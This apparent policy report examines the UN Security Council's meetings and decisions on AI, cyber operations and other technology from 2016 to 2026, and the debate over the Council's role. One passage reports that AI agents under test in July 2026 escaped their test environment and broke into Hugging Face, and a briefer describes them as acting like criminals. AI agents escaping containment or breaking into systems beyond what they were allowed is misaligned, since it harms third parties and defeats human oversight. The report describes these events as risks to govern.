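Britain convened the Council's first meeting on the risks of AI in July 2023, less than four months before it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired the briefing and predicted that AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life". The United States was worried about censorship and repression, and China wanted to prevent AI from becoming a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The invited speakers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

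Secretary-General António Guterres also spoke, announcing an advisory board on AI and asking states to conclude, by 2026, a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control. In November 2026 he returned to the Council and asked states to start negotiating one.

The second formal meeting was held in December 2024, a month before the Biden administration left office. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, chaired it, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. The researchers Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University briefed the members. Between the first and second formal meetings, Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted an Arria-formula meeting on AI and disinformation. Greece hosted another, on trustworthy AI, in April 2025.

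In September 2025 South Korea held the first open debate on AI as its signature event, with President Lee Jae Myung in the chair. So many states wanted to speak that the debate resumed on the following two days. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the expected briefers as Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford. The UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* warned of new chemical and biological weapons within easy reach of malign actors, and of unintended escalation.

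Members disagreed about who should govern the technology. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes a split between those who favored central governance and those who would leave it to national frameworks. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, favored national frameworks and rejected centralized international control of AI. Russia questioned how AI as a general theme related to the Council's mandate. After three formal meetings in just over two years, at least two permanent members were still resisting a larger international role. The change of government in Washington had probably affected the American position more than anything said at the meetings.

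### The meetings of 2026

The United States opened its March 2026 presidency with a meeting on children, technology and education in conflict. Melania Trump, the first lady, presided, according to the *Statement by H.E. Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, Permanent Representative of Latvia* (2026). The Council returned to AI on 2 September in an informal interactive dialogue with a practical focus, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*.

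Three weeks later France held the high-level briefing on AI and international security. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

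Representatives of Facebook, TikTok and Twitter briefed Council members at the closed meeting on hate speech in 2021, and a Google representative did so at the spyware meeting in 2025. In September 2026 the speakers were company heads, who described dangers from their own products.

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke about the summer's incidents. He said the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He called for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism, agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, and the licensing of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. He disputed that competition forced the companies to go so fast, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

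Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align, monitor and secure them. Xinhua reported that he asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share newly found vulnerabilities. Reuters reported that he also told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

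Amodei, who spoke by video, warned of misuse and of capabilities growing faster than developers' ability to control them. Besides the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, he proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models themselves. Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke by video and agreed with the other three that rapid progress brings risks and regulatory problems.

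The states' answers were further apart. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, summarize five of them:

| State | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| France | Foreign minister Barrot, presiding | Capabilities should advance no faster than the ability to understand and control the risks; states should write rules together at the UN |
| Britain | Foreign secretary | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies transparent; the full benefits depend on regulation |
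| China | Ambassador Fu Cong | States should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security |
| United States | Michael Kratsios | Rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to press pause |
| Russia | A deputy ambassador | Humans must control AI, but each state should decide the controls; any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus |

France and Britain were closest to what the briefers wanted. The United States mostly responded to the idea of a pause, which common standards, incident reports and verification do not require. Russia's insistence on dialogue between governments would limit the role of the companies that had just spoken. China's position was compatible with almost any outcome. In this summary, none of the five took up incident reporting, which Bengio and Altman had both requested and which is probably the least demanding item on their lists. There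 is no sign that the Council adopted a text at the meeting.

Greece followed in October with an open debate on emerging technologies and maritime security. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired another on 24 November, on conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted companies to be accountable in the way makers of aircraft and medicines are.

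Much of this resembled what Altman and Amodei had requested in September. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because proposals for shared standards and evaluations had circulated for years. Guterres also warned about AI in military targeting and nuclear command, about falsehoods that make peace talks harder, and about competition for energy and minerals. As in September, the Council does not appear to have adopted a text.

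### Meetings on single incidents

The 28 thematic meetings exclude those that members called in response to a particular event. Three of the excluded meetings show what the Council does when a technological threat has a victim and an alleged culprit.

In October 2019 a large cyberattack hit Georgian government offices, courts, media and businesses. Georgia wrote to the Council in February 2020 without formally requesting a meeting, then approached some members informally. Security Council Report writes that members considered an open briefing but settled on a closed discussion under "any other business", on 5 March. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had called the discussion, then told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia denied it and said nobody had produced evidence. The Council took no formal action. The main result was a public accusation,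 which the three governments could have made without the Council.

The Council moved much faster over Lebanon. On 17 and 18 September 2024, thousands of pagers and other devices used by the armed group Hezbollah exploded, killing dozens of people, including civilians. Lebanon called it a cyberattack, but the devices contained hidden explosives, so "supply-chain sabotage" describes it at least as well. At Algeria's urging, the Council met formally on 20 September under its existing item on the Middle East. Russia suggested that Lebanon use a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, which states had created through the General Assembly. The Council issued no text afterwards, and within days Israel began a much larger bombing campaign.

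Poland also got a formal meeting within days, on 12 September 2025, after drones entered its airspace on the night of 9 September. Russia called the allegations baseless, and the Council again adopted nothing. NATO announced extra air defenses for its eastern members the same day, but its planning had begun before the Council met.

The Council seems to meet sooner over physical damage or a visible military threat than over a purely digital attack. It took two or three days to meet in these three cases, compared with more than four months for Georgia. Agreement was no easier to reach. Russia, the accused state in two of the cases, has a veto, and in the third Israel could count on US support.

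Many states do not ask for a meeting. Albania told the Council in September 2022 that it had cut diplomatic relations with Iran over a "heavy cyberattack" on its government systems, an accusation Iran rejected. Albania was then a Council member and could have raised the attack under "any other business". Its next entry in the table is the general meeting on critical infrastructure that it convened with the United States eight months later.

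### Who convenes the meetings

States convened 12 of the 13 formal meetings during their own Council presidencies. The exception was the ransomware briefing of November 2024, which the United States arranged during Britain's presidency. Elected members convened seven of the formal meetings, the United States four, and Britain and France one each. China has convened only informal meetings. Russia has convened none of the 28 meetings, although it organized a 2014 debate on peacekeeping that covered surveillance drones.

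The number of meetings varies with which states sit on the Council. There were five in 2021, Estonia's last year as a member, and one in 2022. The number peaked at six in 2024, when South Korea, Switzerland and the United States each convened two. The run of formal meetings in autumn 2026 partly reflects the alphabetical rotation of the presidency, which passed from France to Greece to Latvia. Each had its own interest in the subject. *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026), from Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names new technologies as a priority alongside Ukraine. Three meetings in three months are therefore not evidence that the Council as a whole had become more concerned.

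Technology has no agenda item of its own, and seven of the nine formal meetings on it up to 2025 took place under the general item "Maintenance of international peace and security". Small arms, by contrast, became a separate agenda item with the Dutch debate of 1999. At the 2024 cyber debate, South Korea suggested that the Council request regular reports on cyber threats, and the United Arab Emirates proposed an annual report from the Secretary-General. Either would have given members a reason to meet regardless of which country held the presidency, but neither existed by March 2026.

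An informal expert group may provide some continuity. Security Council Report recommended one that month, noting that interested members could set it up without a Council decision, as others had done for the protection of civilians in 2009 and climate in 2020. The new group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) for the November debate. Attendance at such groups is voluntary and they do not negotiate texts, so this one will depend on members willing to run it. Greece leaves the Council at the end of 2026, and Latvia is unlikely to hold the presidency again before its term ends at the end of 2027.

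## What the Council adopted on technology, and why it adopted so little

Since 2016 the Council has adopted two texts devoted to technology, both presidential statements. India drafted the first, on technology in peacekeeping, in August 2021, and Switzerland drafted the second, on scientific developments, in October 2024. No meeting solely on cyber operations or solely on AI is known to have produced a text.

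India circulated its draft at the end of July 2021, and members settled it after two rounds of comments and one video conference, according to Security Council Report's *Peacekeeping* (2021). The draft went through the silence procedure, under which a text stands unless a member objects before a deadline. Members objected twice. One wanted a reference to gender, which India added. Another wanted to limit the text to peacekeepers' safety, but the compromise also covered the protection of civilians. The Council recognized that technology could be a "force multiplier" for missions and encouraged the Secretary-General to include updates on new technology in his periodic reports, "as appropriate".

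In its March 2026 study, Security Council Report writes that the Council has adopted only one product on technology as a standalone theme, which leaves out India's 2021 statement. In 2021 it had called that text the first standalone statement on technology in peacekeeping, and the Permanent Mission of India to the UN likewise called it the first Council document on that topic. The two descriptions are compatible because the 2021 statement treats technology as a means of doing something the Council already does, whereas the 2024 statement is about the effect of science on peace and security in general. But this report counts both statements, because the study includes India's debate among its 23 technology meetings, and a count that leaves out the statement should leave out the meeting too.

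There is no sign of a third in 2026. Accounts of the meetings in September, October and November mention no text. UN News prepared a list of key facts for the debate on 24 November, which Global Issues republished. The only Council position on technology in the list was the "force multiplier" line from 2021, which suggests that members had not just agreed on something newer. A presidential statement planned for 11 September 2026 touched on new technology, but its subject was terrorism.

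### What the Council agreed to in 2024

Switzerland prepared its statement over several months. It held an Arria-formula meeting on science in May 2024 and three sessions for visiting Council members in Geneva in August. Security Council Report's *Briefing on "Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments"* (2024) recounts that Switzerland introduced a draft on 4 October. Members met once in person and continued by email. They broke silence three times, objecting to text that would otherwise have been considered agreed, before the Council adopted a revised draft on 21 October, the day of the Swiss briefing.

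The briefers, who included two specialists in brain implants, could not have affected the wording much, because members had nearly finished negotiating it before the meeting. The meeting mattered mainly because it gave the negotiators a deadline. The wider Swiss campaign is much more likely to have caused the statement, because Switzerland convened the meeting and wrote the draft, and no other member is known to have been working on one.

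The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024) has ten paragraphs and makes no requests of anyone. The Council "recognizes" something in five of them, and in the rest it reaffirms, acknowledges, reiterates, takes note or expresses a commitment. Much of the text is about development, including voluntary technology transfer, training, and women's access to scientific work. Several members had asked for more on the gap between rich and poor countries. The Council came closest to a warning in the sixth paragraph, on the possibility that converging fields of science will bring "an unprecedented acceleration in capabilities and breakthroughs" this decade, with good and bad effects. The statement does not mention AI, cyber operations or weapons by name.

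The only promise is in the last paragraph, where the Council expresses its "continued commitment" to take scientific advances into account "more systematically, where appropriate, and in line with its mandate", to the extent that they affect peace and security. The word "continued" implies that it was already doing so. There is no date, responsible official or report to compare against, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that the Council had broken this promise.

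Switzerland had asked for more. The table compares its early drafts with the result.

| Subject | Early drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The Secretary-General to brief the Council every year and cover scientific advances in his reports on countries | Nothing |
| Expert advice | References to expert advice and to partnerships with scientific bodies | Nothing |
| Foresight | The Council to "anticipate" the effects of science as well as take them into account | Only "take into account" |
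| Peace operations | Science to inform peace operations, early warning, and conflict prevention and resolution | A general commitment that names no field of work |
| Law and ethics | International law, including humanitarian and human rights law; responsible and ethical use | International law and the UN Charter |
| General Assembly | No acknowledgement of its work | The Council takes note of the Assembly's processes and resolutions |

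Security Council Report says the language on reporting and the language on law and ethics were each cut at the request of one member, and in a later study it says the same about peace operations. It does not name the members, and they may not have been the same one. Russia is a plausible source of the objection on peace operations, because it argued at the briefing that the Council "should not encroach" on the General Assembly's committee on peacekeeping. That evidence is circumstantial, and China has also been wary of surveillance technology in UN missions.

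Cutting the paragraph on reporting probably mattered most, because an annual briefing would have brought science back to the Council every year, whoever held the presidency. Someone most likely objected to the scope, since the Swiss paragraph would have covered every country on the Council's agenda. Members can hardly have objected to the Secretary-General reporting on technology at all, because they had accepted a mild version of the idea for peacekeeping in 2021.

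Losing the word "anticipate" was more embarrassing than important. The meeting's title began with "Anticipating", and Britain's ambassador, Woodward, argued there that the Council "must remain ahead of emerging threats" (*The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves*). The adopted text still repeats a call for "strategic foresight", so members evidently did not object to looking ahead as long as it did not oblige the Council to do anything.

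### Whether the Council then behaved differently

The Council held six thematic meetings on technology in the two years before the statement and at least eight in the two years after it. The statement accounts for little of this small rise. The United States convened the first three of the eight, within three months, on subjects it was already pursuing. All eight still depended on individual states taking the initiative.

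There is little other evidence of more systematic attention. Security Council Report found in March 2026 that the thematic meetings on cyber threats had not led the Council to discuss these threats routinely in its work on particular countries. Six months later, the NYU Center on International Cooperation concluded that the Council still lacked structured access to technical expertise on AI and did not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries. Switzerland's early drafts had contained provisions to address both gaps.

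Accepting the statement did not commit Russia to much either. Security Council Report interprets the statement as agreement among all five permanent members that technology deserves more systematic attention where it affects peace and security. But eleven months after accepting it, Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI as a general theme.

The informal expert group on technology, which first met in November 2026, is the best candidate for an effect of the 2024 statement. When Security Council Report proposed such a group in March 2026, it presented its proposals as consistent with the commitment made in 2024, so the statement at least gave advocates a text to cite. But the group would probably exist without the statement, since it needed no Council decision and came 25 months later.

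### Two texts the Council did not adopt

Estonia had tried to get a statement on cyber operations three years before Switzerland's success. After chairing the open debate of June 2021, it approached the other members one by one with a draft. According to Security Council Report, the draft expressed concern about malicious uses of information technology and called for cooperation to prevent conflict. It also noted that existing legal obligations apply to what states do online and recognized the progress in the General Assembly's expert and working groups.

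Almost none of this was new. States had affirmed by consensus in those groups that international law applies in cyberspace. Members generally supported Estonia's aims, but they disagreed about the wording on international law, and some feared that a Council text would pre-empt or disturb the Assembly's discussions. Estonia gave up without formally tabling the draft, so the attempt does not appear in the voting record.

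Governments refused to repeat in the Council what they had accepted in the General Assembly partly because their agreement was shallow. All five permanent members accept that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, but Russia has said that the application of international law there "should not be automatic", and the five disagree over when a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack that justifies self-defense. The Council, unlike the Assembly, can also act on a legal conclusion, for example by imposing sanctions, so members have more reason to fight over the wording. Agreement was also difficult outside the Council. In September 2024, negotiators for all UN members were drafting the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration of common aims, and dropped a passage that would have reaffirmed the relevance of international law to cyberspace and addressed the military uses of AI.

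The same 15 members agreed to India's peacekeeping statement less than two months after Estonia's debate. The two drafts differed mainly in what they implied for governments, since India's concerned equipment for UN missions while Estonia's concerned how states may treat each other. The contrast suggests that members can agree more easily on technology as a tool than on the need for states to refrain from misusing it.

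The second text is the joint statement on AI that Slovenia issued with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's term. The four states recognized AI's potential, warned that irresponsible use could worsen existing conflicts, and described AI as an "enabler" of cyber and information threats. They took no position on who should govern AI but said, as the Stimson Center reports, that any use must comply with humanitarian and human rights law. They also urged states to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". The reference to both bodies of law and the verb "anticipate" had been dropped from the Swiss text 14 months earlier.

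States issue statements of this kind when they expect the full Council not to agree. No public evidence shows that Slovenia first offered the text to all 15 members, but after 2024 it had good reason to expect the same cuts, which a group statement avoids. Few members signed, even among the sympathetic ones. Britain and South Korea, which had each convened a formal meeting on AI, did not. France and Greece followed up with technology meetings during their presidencies in September and October 2026, but Greece had already hosted an AI meeting in April 2025 with French support, so the statement probably reflected existing interest more than it created any.

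### Products per meeting

| Meetings counted | Number | Products | Products per 100 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thematic meetings on technology, 2016 to September 2025 | 23 | 2 | 9 |
| Formal meetings in that period | 9 | 2 | 22 |
| All thematic meetings, 2016 to November 2026 | 28 | 2 | 7 |
| Formal meetings in that period | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Meetings on cyber operations alone | 10 (3 formal) | 0 | 0 |
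| Meetings on AI alone | 7 (4 formal) | 0 | 0 |

Counting only formal meetings is fairer, because the Council cannot adopt anything at an informal one. Informal meetings do contribute, though, as the Swiss one in May 2024 did, so the true yield is somewhere between the two rates. Without the peacekeeping statement and its debate, the Council adopted one product from 27 meetings over the whole period, 12 of them formal.

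The Council has held four formal meetings on AI without adopting a text, but this is only weak evidence that AI is an especially difficult subject. If each formal meeting had a one-in-five chance of producing a text, which is close to the rate up to 2025, four meetings in a row would produce none about 41% of the time. The reasons to think a text on AI would be especially difficult come from the negotiations of 2021 and 2024 and from what the permanent members have said since.

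These rates also combine how often states sought a text with how often they succeeded. Only India, Estonia and Switzerland are known to have circulated a draft on technology as a theme, and two of the three succeeded. Other attempts probably went unrecorded, and many conveners may have settled for a meeting because they expected a draft to fail. Even so, the 28 meetings led to few adopted texts partly because some states wanted only a discussion.

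Governments that suffer cyberattacks have also asked the Council for little, so it can hardly be blamed for adopting little. None of the letters about cyber incidents that Security Council Report cites, from Albania, Georgia, Iran and others, describes the incident as a use of force or an armed attack. Few such letters invoke Article 39, the usual first step towards binding measures.

Counting adopted texts may miss a slower effect. The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council's debates contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. On this view, each time governments endorse "meaningful human control" of weapons in the Council, a contrary position becomes a little harder to defend. This is possible because public statements can be evidence of what a state accepts as law. However,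 Russia and the United States also put objections on record at these meetings, and governments repeat many of the same phrases in the General Assembly. It would be very difficult to isolate what the Council's debates added.

### The case for leaving technology to the General Assembly

The members and other states that want a small role for the Council rely on four premises, though few of them hold all four.

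One argument for leaving rules to the General Assembly is that all states should help make rules that apply to all of them. Egypt told the June 2024 cyber debate that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body", because norms require an inclusive and transparent process. Russia makes a similar point when it praises the Assembly's working group for including all states on an equal footing. Several supporters of Council action agree. Switzerland said at the same debate that developing rules of behavior was a matter for the Assembly. The joint statement that South Korea delivered for 63 states and the European Union called for the Council to address cyber threats more comprehensively, in a way that would reinforce the Assembly's work and the norms already agreed there.

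Some states see a role for the Council in making rules. Mozambique suggested that it could help to set norms. Karol Nawrocki, Poland's president, told the September 2025 AI debate that the Council could take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. Morocco proposed a measure like resolution 1540 to deal with AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. That resolution set binding rules for all states, so the Council can make such rules, though many governments would prefer that it not do so regularly.

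Even if Egypt is right, its argument applies only to making rules. South Korea proposed regular reports, Germany proposed investigations under Article 34, and Slovenia proposed adding cybercriminals to sanctions lists. None of these proposals would create a norm that the Assembly had not approved.

The next premise is that debating one subject in two places damages both debates. Brazil stated it most clearly in May 2023, when it warned that another forum for cyber issues could "work at cross-purposes" with a single global track, use up scarce resources and make consensus harder. Russia went further, saying that duplication "could nullify all the results achieved over decades" in the Assembly. China's preference for more specialized platforms is related, although its stated concern was technical depth rather than damage to the Assembly.

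The record since then does not support the strong version of this argument, that Council involvement would disrupt the Assembly's negotiations. The Council held open debates on cyber threats in 2021 and 2024, and in July 2025 the working group still adopted its final report and recommended a permanent forum. The worst duplication so far happened inside the Assembly, which in 2018 created two cyber bodies with similar mandates, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. The burden on small delegations is a more believable concern, since their few diplomats must cover every forum. Brazil itself left room for the Council to respond to particular incidents with tangible effects on peace. The argument is also weaker for AI than for cyber operations, because the UN has no comparably long-standing negotiation on AI and security for the Council to disrupt.

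Russia also argues that attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is too unreliable for the Council to debate cyber operations usefully. The argument has some merit, because the evidence is often spread over several countries and tracing an attack to one computer may not reveal who gave the order. A meeting on an alleged attack can easily consist of an accusation and a denial, which is roughly what happened when members discussed Georgia in 2020.

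The difficulty of identifying attackers does not justify avoiding the whole subject, because the Council investigates other events in which responsibility is disputed. Germany proposed that kind of inquiry. The Council can also debate how to protect hospitals or report ransomware without naming a culprit. Russia itself has not always waited for certainty before making accusations. In April 2024, two months before it urged the Council to be cautious, it sent the Secretary-General a letter accusing other states, mainly the United States, of more than 12 million cyberattacks on its election commission's website.

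The remaining premise concerns AI. Russia doubts that such a broad theme is clearly connected to the Council's mandate, and Brazil warned in 2023 against treating AI too much as a security problem. France answered at the September 2026 briefing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise more accessible, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Slovenia had earlier asked for regular briefings on AI and wanted its risks included in discussions of particular countries, which would avoid the problem of breadth. China does not seem to share Russia's doubt, since in September 2025 it asked the Council to prioritize the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups.

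Breadth has not in fact prevented agreement. "Scientific developments" is a much wider subject than AI, and it is the one on which the Council adopted a text. Perhaps its width helped, since a statement that names no technology gives no government a particular program to defend. Russia's own practice also suggests that relevance depends partly on the subject. It called an Arria-formula meeting for 29 December 2025 on the "uncontrolled use" of satellites in low orbit, as Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* records. (The study's list of technology meetings does not include it.)

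Together, the premises make a respectable case against the Council writing a general code for cyberspace or AI. They make a much weaker case against an annual briefing by the Secretary-General or a source of scientific advice, which were among the proposals members cut in 2024. An annual briefing might overlap with the yearly report on science and security that the Assembly already receives, but the Council could avoid this by discussing the same report.

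Some governments presumably have reasons they do not state. Russia could block an unwelcome outcome by veto in the Council or by withholding consensus in the working group. A Council meeting adds publicity for accusations, and Russia has been the accused state more than once.

### The American objection

Moving AI from the Council to the Assembly would satisfy Russia but not the United States, which rejects centralized international control of AI altogether. According to the United Nations, the US representative at the September 2025 debate also listed concern about "so-called 'existential risks'" among the dangers to progress. A year later Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue, in the Council or elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

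The American position does not rule out Council meetings either. The United States convened one on children and technology on 2 March 2026, and another three days later on energy and the critical minerals that AI and other technologies require. The position also does not exclude a text against a specific misuse, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons, as long as the text does not set up international supervision of developers.

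Russia would object to a presidential statement on AI that gave the Council general authority over the subject, and the United States would object to one that pointed towards central oversight anywhere. Those limits leave room for a statement much like the 2024 text, with "AI" in place of "scientific developments", which would be easy to adopt and have little effect.

A statement on the Council's own use of AI, in early warning or peacekeeping, might achieve more. The NYU Center on International Cooperation thinks this could be a less contested place to start than regulating military AI. The 2021 peacekeeping statement supports that view, but in 2024 one member's objection was enough to remove a reference to using science in peace operations.

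## Technology in the Council's sanctions, counter-terrorism and peacekeeping decisions

The Council has dealt with technology for longer and in more detail in its decisions on terrorism, sanctions and peacekeeping than in its meetings on technology. Some of those decisions bind every UN member. Several came before November 2016, when Spain and Senegal held the first of the 28 thematic meetings, so the meetings cannot have caused them.

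### Counter-terrorism resolutions since 2001

Security Council Report finds that the Council has engaged with technology more consistently under counter-terrorism than under any other agenda item. Members that disagree about what governments may do online agree more easily about terrorists. The Council also has the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which works on the subject between meetings. The Council set it up through resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. All 15 Council members sit on the committee, which later acquired an expert staff.

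| Resolution | What the Council added on technology |
|---|---|
| 1373 (2001) | States should exchange information on terrorists' use of communications technologies |
| 2129 (2013) | Terrorists use the internet to incite, recruit, raise money and plan; the committee's staff should keep working on this |
| 2253 (2015) | The asset freeze on ISIL and al-Qaida covers resources used for internet hosting |
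| 2341 (2017) | Protecting critical infrastructure from terrorists includes cybersecurity |
| 2370 (2017) | Condemnation of the flow of weapons to terrorists extends to drones and their parts |
| 2396 (2017) | States must collect biometric data to identify terrorists, and should work with technology companies on digital evidence |
| 2462 (2019) | Terrorists may use virtual assets and crowdfunding to move or raise money |
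| 2617 (2021) | Terrorists increasingly misuse drones; the committee's staff also works on "other emerging technologies" |
| 2734 (2024) | Concern about ISIL and al-Qaida's use of the internet extends to "other new and emerging technologies" |

The Council's list of technologies grew, but much of the wording hardly changed. In 2013 the Council noted that terrorists used the internet to "incite, recruit, fund, or plan terrorist acts", and the same phrase appears in resolution 2734, eleven years later.

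The rule on biometric data is the most demanding item in the table. The Council used the verb "decides", so every state has to build systems for collecting fingerprints, photographs or similar data. The United States drafted the resolution in late 2017, when ISIL was losing its territory and governments feared that foreign fighters would return home unnoticed. The Council had held only one thematic meeting on technology by then, on cybersecurity. That meeting passes the timing test because it came before the resolution, but there is no sign of a mechanism connecting it to the biometric rule.

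Most of the other texts express concern or encourage cooperation. Security Council Report notes that the Council has dealt with newer technologies mainly through its committees and non-binding guidance, and has added few binding obligations. States would have addressed online propaganda and encrypted messaging in counter-terrorism even without a debate on technology, because their own police were asking for help with both.

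### Ukraine's resolution on critical infrastructure

Resolution 2341 is the best example of a Council decision on technology that a meeting helped to produce, though the meeting is not among the 28. On 21 November 2016 Ukraine, then an elected member, held an Arria-formula meeting on protecting critical infrastructure from terrorists. Its concept note covered physical attacks and cyberattacks. Twelve weeks later, during its presidency, Ukraine held an open debate on the same subject, where the Council adopted the resolution.

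The informal meeting could plausibly have led to the resolution, since the timing fits and Ukraine convened both meetings and promoted the text. But the meeting was one step in Ukraine's campaign, and Ukraine would probably have sought a resolution without it. The Counter-Terrorism Committee had already held open briefings on infrastructure in June 2014 and June 2015. Ukraine also had a strong reason of its own to pursue the subject, because hackers had cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers there in December 2015.

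As of March 2026, resolution 2341 was still the only Council resolution to use the word "cybersecurity". The word is the eighth of 11 items in a list of protective measures, between identity checks and physical barriers. Ukraine got it into the resolution by presenting the problem as terrorism. As a result, the resolution did not address attacks by states, although Ukraine blamed Russia for the attack on its power grid. Russia would probably have vetoed a text about state attacks.

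Spain and Senegal's meeting on cybersecurity took place one week after Ukraine's meeting and 11 weeks before the resolution. Judging by dates alone, it is almost as likely as Ukraine's to have influenced the text, though neither Spain nor Senegal is known to have followed it with a draft.

The resolution led to some practical work. It told the committee to examine how states protected their infrastructure. In 2018 the committee's staff, Interpol and the UN's counter-terrorism office published a collection of good practices, which they updated in 2022. By November 2025, according to a report by the staff and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, many states had begun to address digital threats to infrastructure through laws and national strategies. Others had not, because they lacked capacity or found the legislation difficult. The report does not show how many states acted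 because of the resolution.

### The Delhi Declaration and the principles on drones

India chaired the Counter-Terrorism Committee in 2022 and hosted its special meeting on new technologies in Mumbai and New Delhi on 28 and 29 October. Members discussed drones, the internet, and digital payments and fundraising. They adopted the non-binding Delhi Declaration, in which the committee said it would write guiding principles on these subjects.

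The committee adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on drones in December 2023, almost 14 months later. They advise states to include drones in their counter-terrorism strategies and laws, improve detection and response, and share information. The Algeria Guiding Principles, on financial technology, followed in January 2025. By March 2026 the committee had still not adopted an equivalent for the internet. Security Council Report suggests that the internet is more politically sensitive and that drafters had fewer international standards to build on. They could use the work of the civil aviation organization for drones, and that of the body that sets standards against money laundering for payments.

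The meeting clearly had effects, since the committee went on to write two sets of the principles promised in the declaration. It differed from a Council briefing because the committee had staff, a continuing mandate and an agreed list of next steps. The committee's members were the same 15 states that sit on the Council, so the political obstacles to agreement on technology are evidently smaller in some settings than in others.

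Evidence that the principles changed what states do is harder to find. The United Nations' *Addressing the Growing Threat of Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) describes an event on 1 July 2026 at which the committee's staff, several governments and the civil aviation organization were still looking for practical ways to implement measures against terrorist drones. The UAE led the work on the principles as committee chair, and its Mission to the UN has likewise called for turning existing guidance "into practical capabilities", citing recent attacks on the country's Barakah nuclear power plant.

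### The terrorism statement of September 2026

The Council adopted a presidential statement on terrorism on 11 September 2026, at a meeting France called for the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the Council expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, particularly the internet, while recognizing that innovation could also help counter terrorism. The Council also described terrorists' increasing misuse of drones to attack infrastructure and public places and to traffic drugs and arms, and urged states to cooperate against such uses.

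It is less clear whether the statement names AI. Xinhua's summary does not mention it. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes a passage that lists drones, satellites, social media and artificial intelligence, but attributes it to a "press statement". The passage also includes a call for the Council to "establish an effective system" against terrorist use of these technologies, which sounds more like a summary of the discussion than negotiated text. On this evidence, the statement certainly covers drones, but it may cover AI only under the general heading of new technologies.

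An explicit reference to AI would have been notable, because none of the Council texts in Security Council Report's preliminary compilation of technology language, which runs to 2025, mentions AI. The wording on technology was evidently contentious, since a UN News preview republished by Global Issues reported tense talks over "new tech language" and over which terrorist groups to name.

The preview called this the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, and Mehta (2026), in *Together, We Hunted Down Bin Laden*, repeated the claim. It appears to be wrong, because ThePrint's *Under India's presidency, UNSC adopts statement underscoring obligation of nations* records one in December 2022, about seven weeks after the Delhi meeting, and the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025) records another. The Council therefore adopts such texts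 fairly often, and this one needs no special explanation.

France's briefing with the heads of AI companies took place 12 days after the statement, so it cannot have influenced the text. The informal dialogue on AI on 2 September took place nine days before the statement and could have affected the final negotiations, but there is no evidence that it did.

The interest in AI more likely comes from routine reporting. The Secretary-General reports to the Council on ISIL every six months. At the February 2026 briefing on his report, speakers warned about the group's growing use of cryptocurrencies, drones and advanced AI (United Nations, 2026). The next report, in August, again described terrorists exploiting AI (United Nations, 2026). In 2024, Switzerland had wanted similar regular reporting on science.

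### North Korea's cyber theft

The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea's nuclear and missile programs since 2006. In 2009 it created a panel of experts to report on how states enforced them and how North Korea evaded them. Over the following years the panel documented thefts from banks and cryptocurrency companies, ransomware, and espionage against governments and others involved in enforcing the sanctions. It considered cybercrime a low-risk, high-reward way to raise money and concluded that the proceeds helped pay for prohibited weapons.

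After the panel closed in 2024, a group of states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue its work outside the UN. The table includes estimates from both bodies. The periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

| Period | Estimated theft | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2019 | As much as $2 billion | Panel, August 2019 |
| 2019 to November 2020 | About $316 million | Panel, March 2021 |
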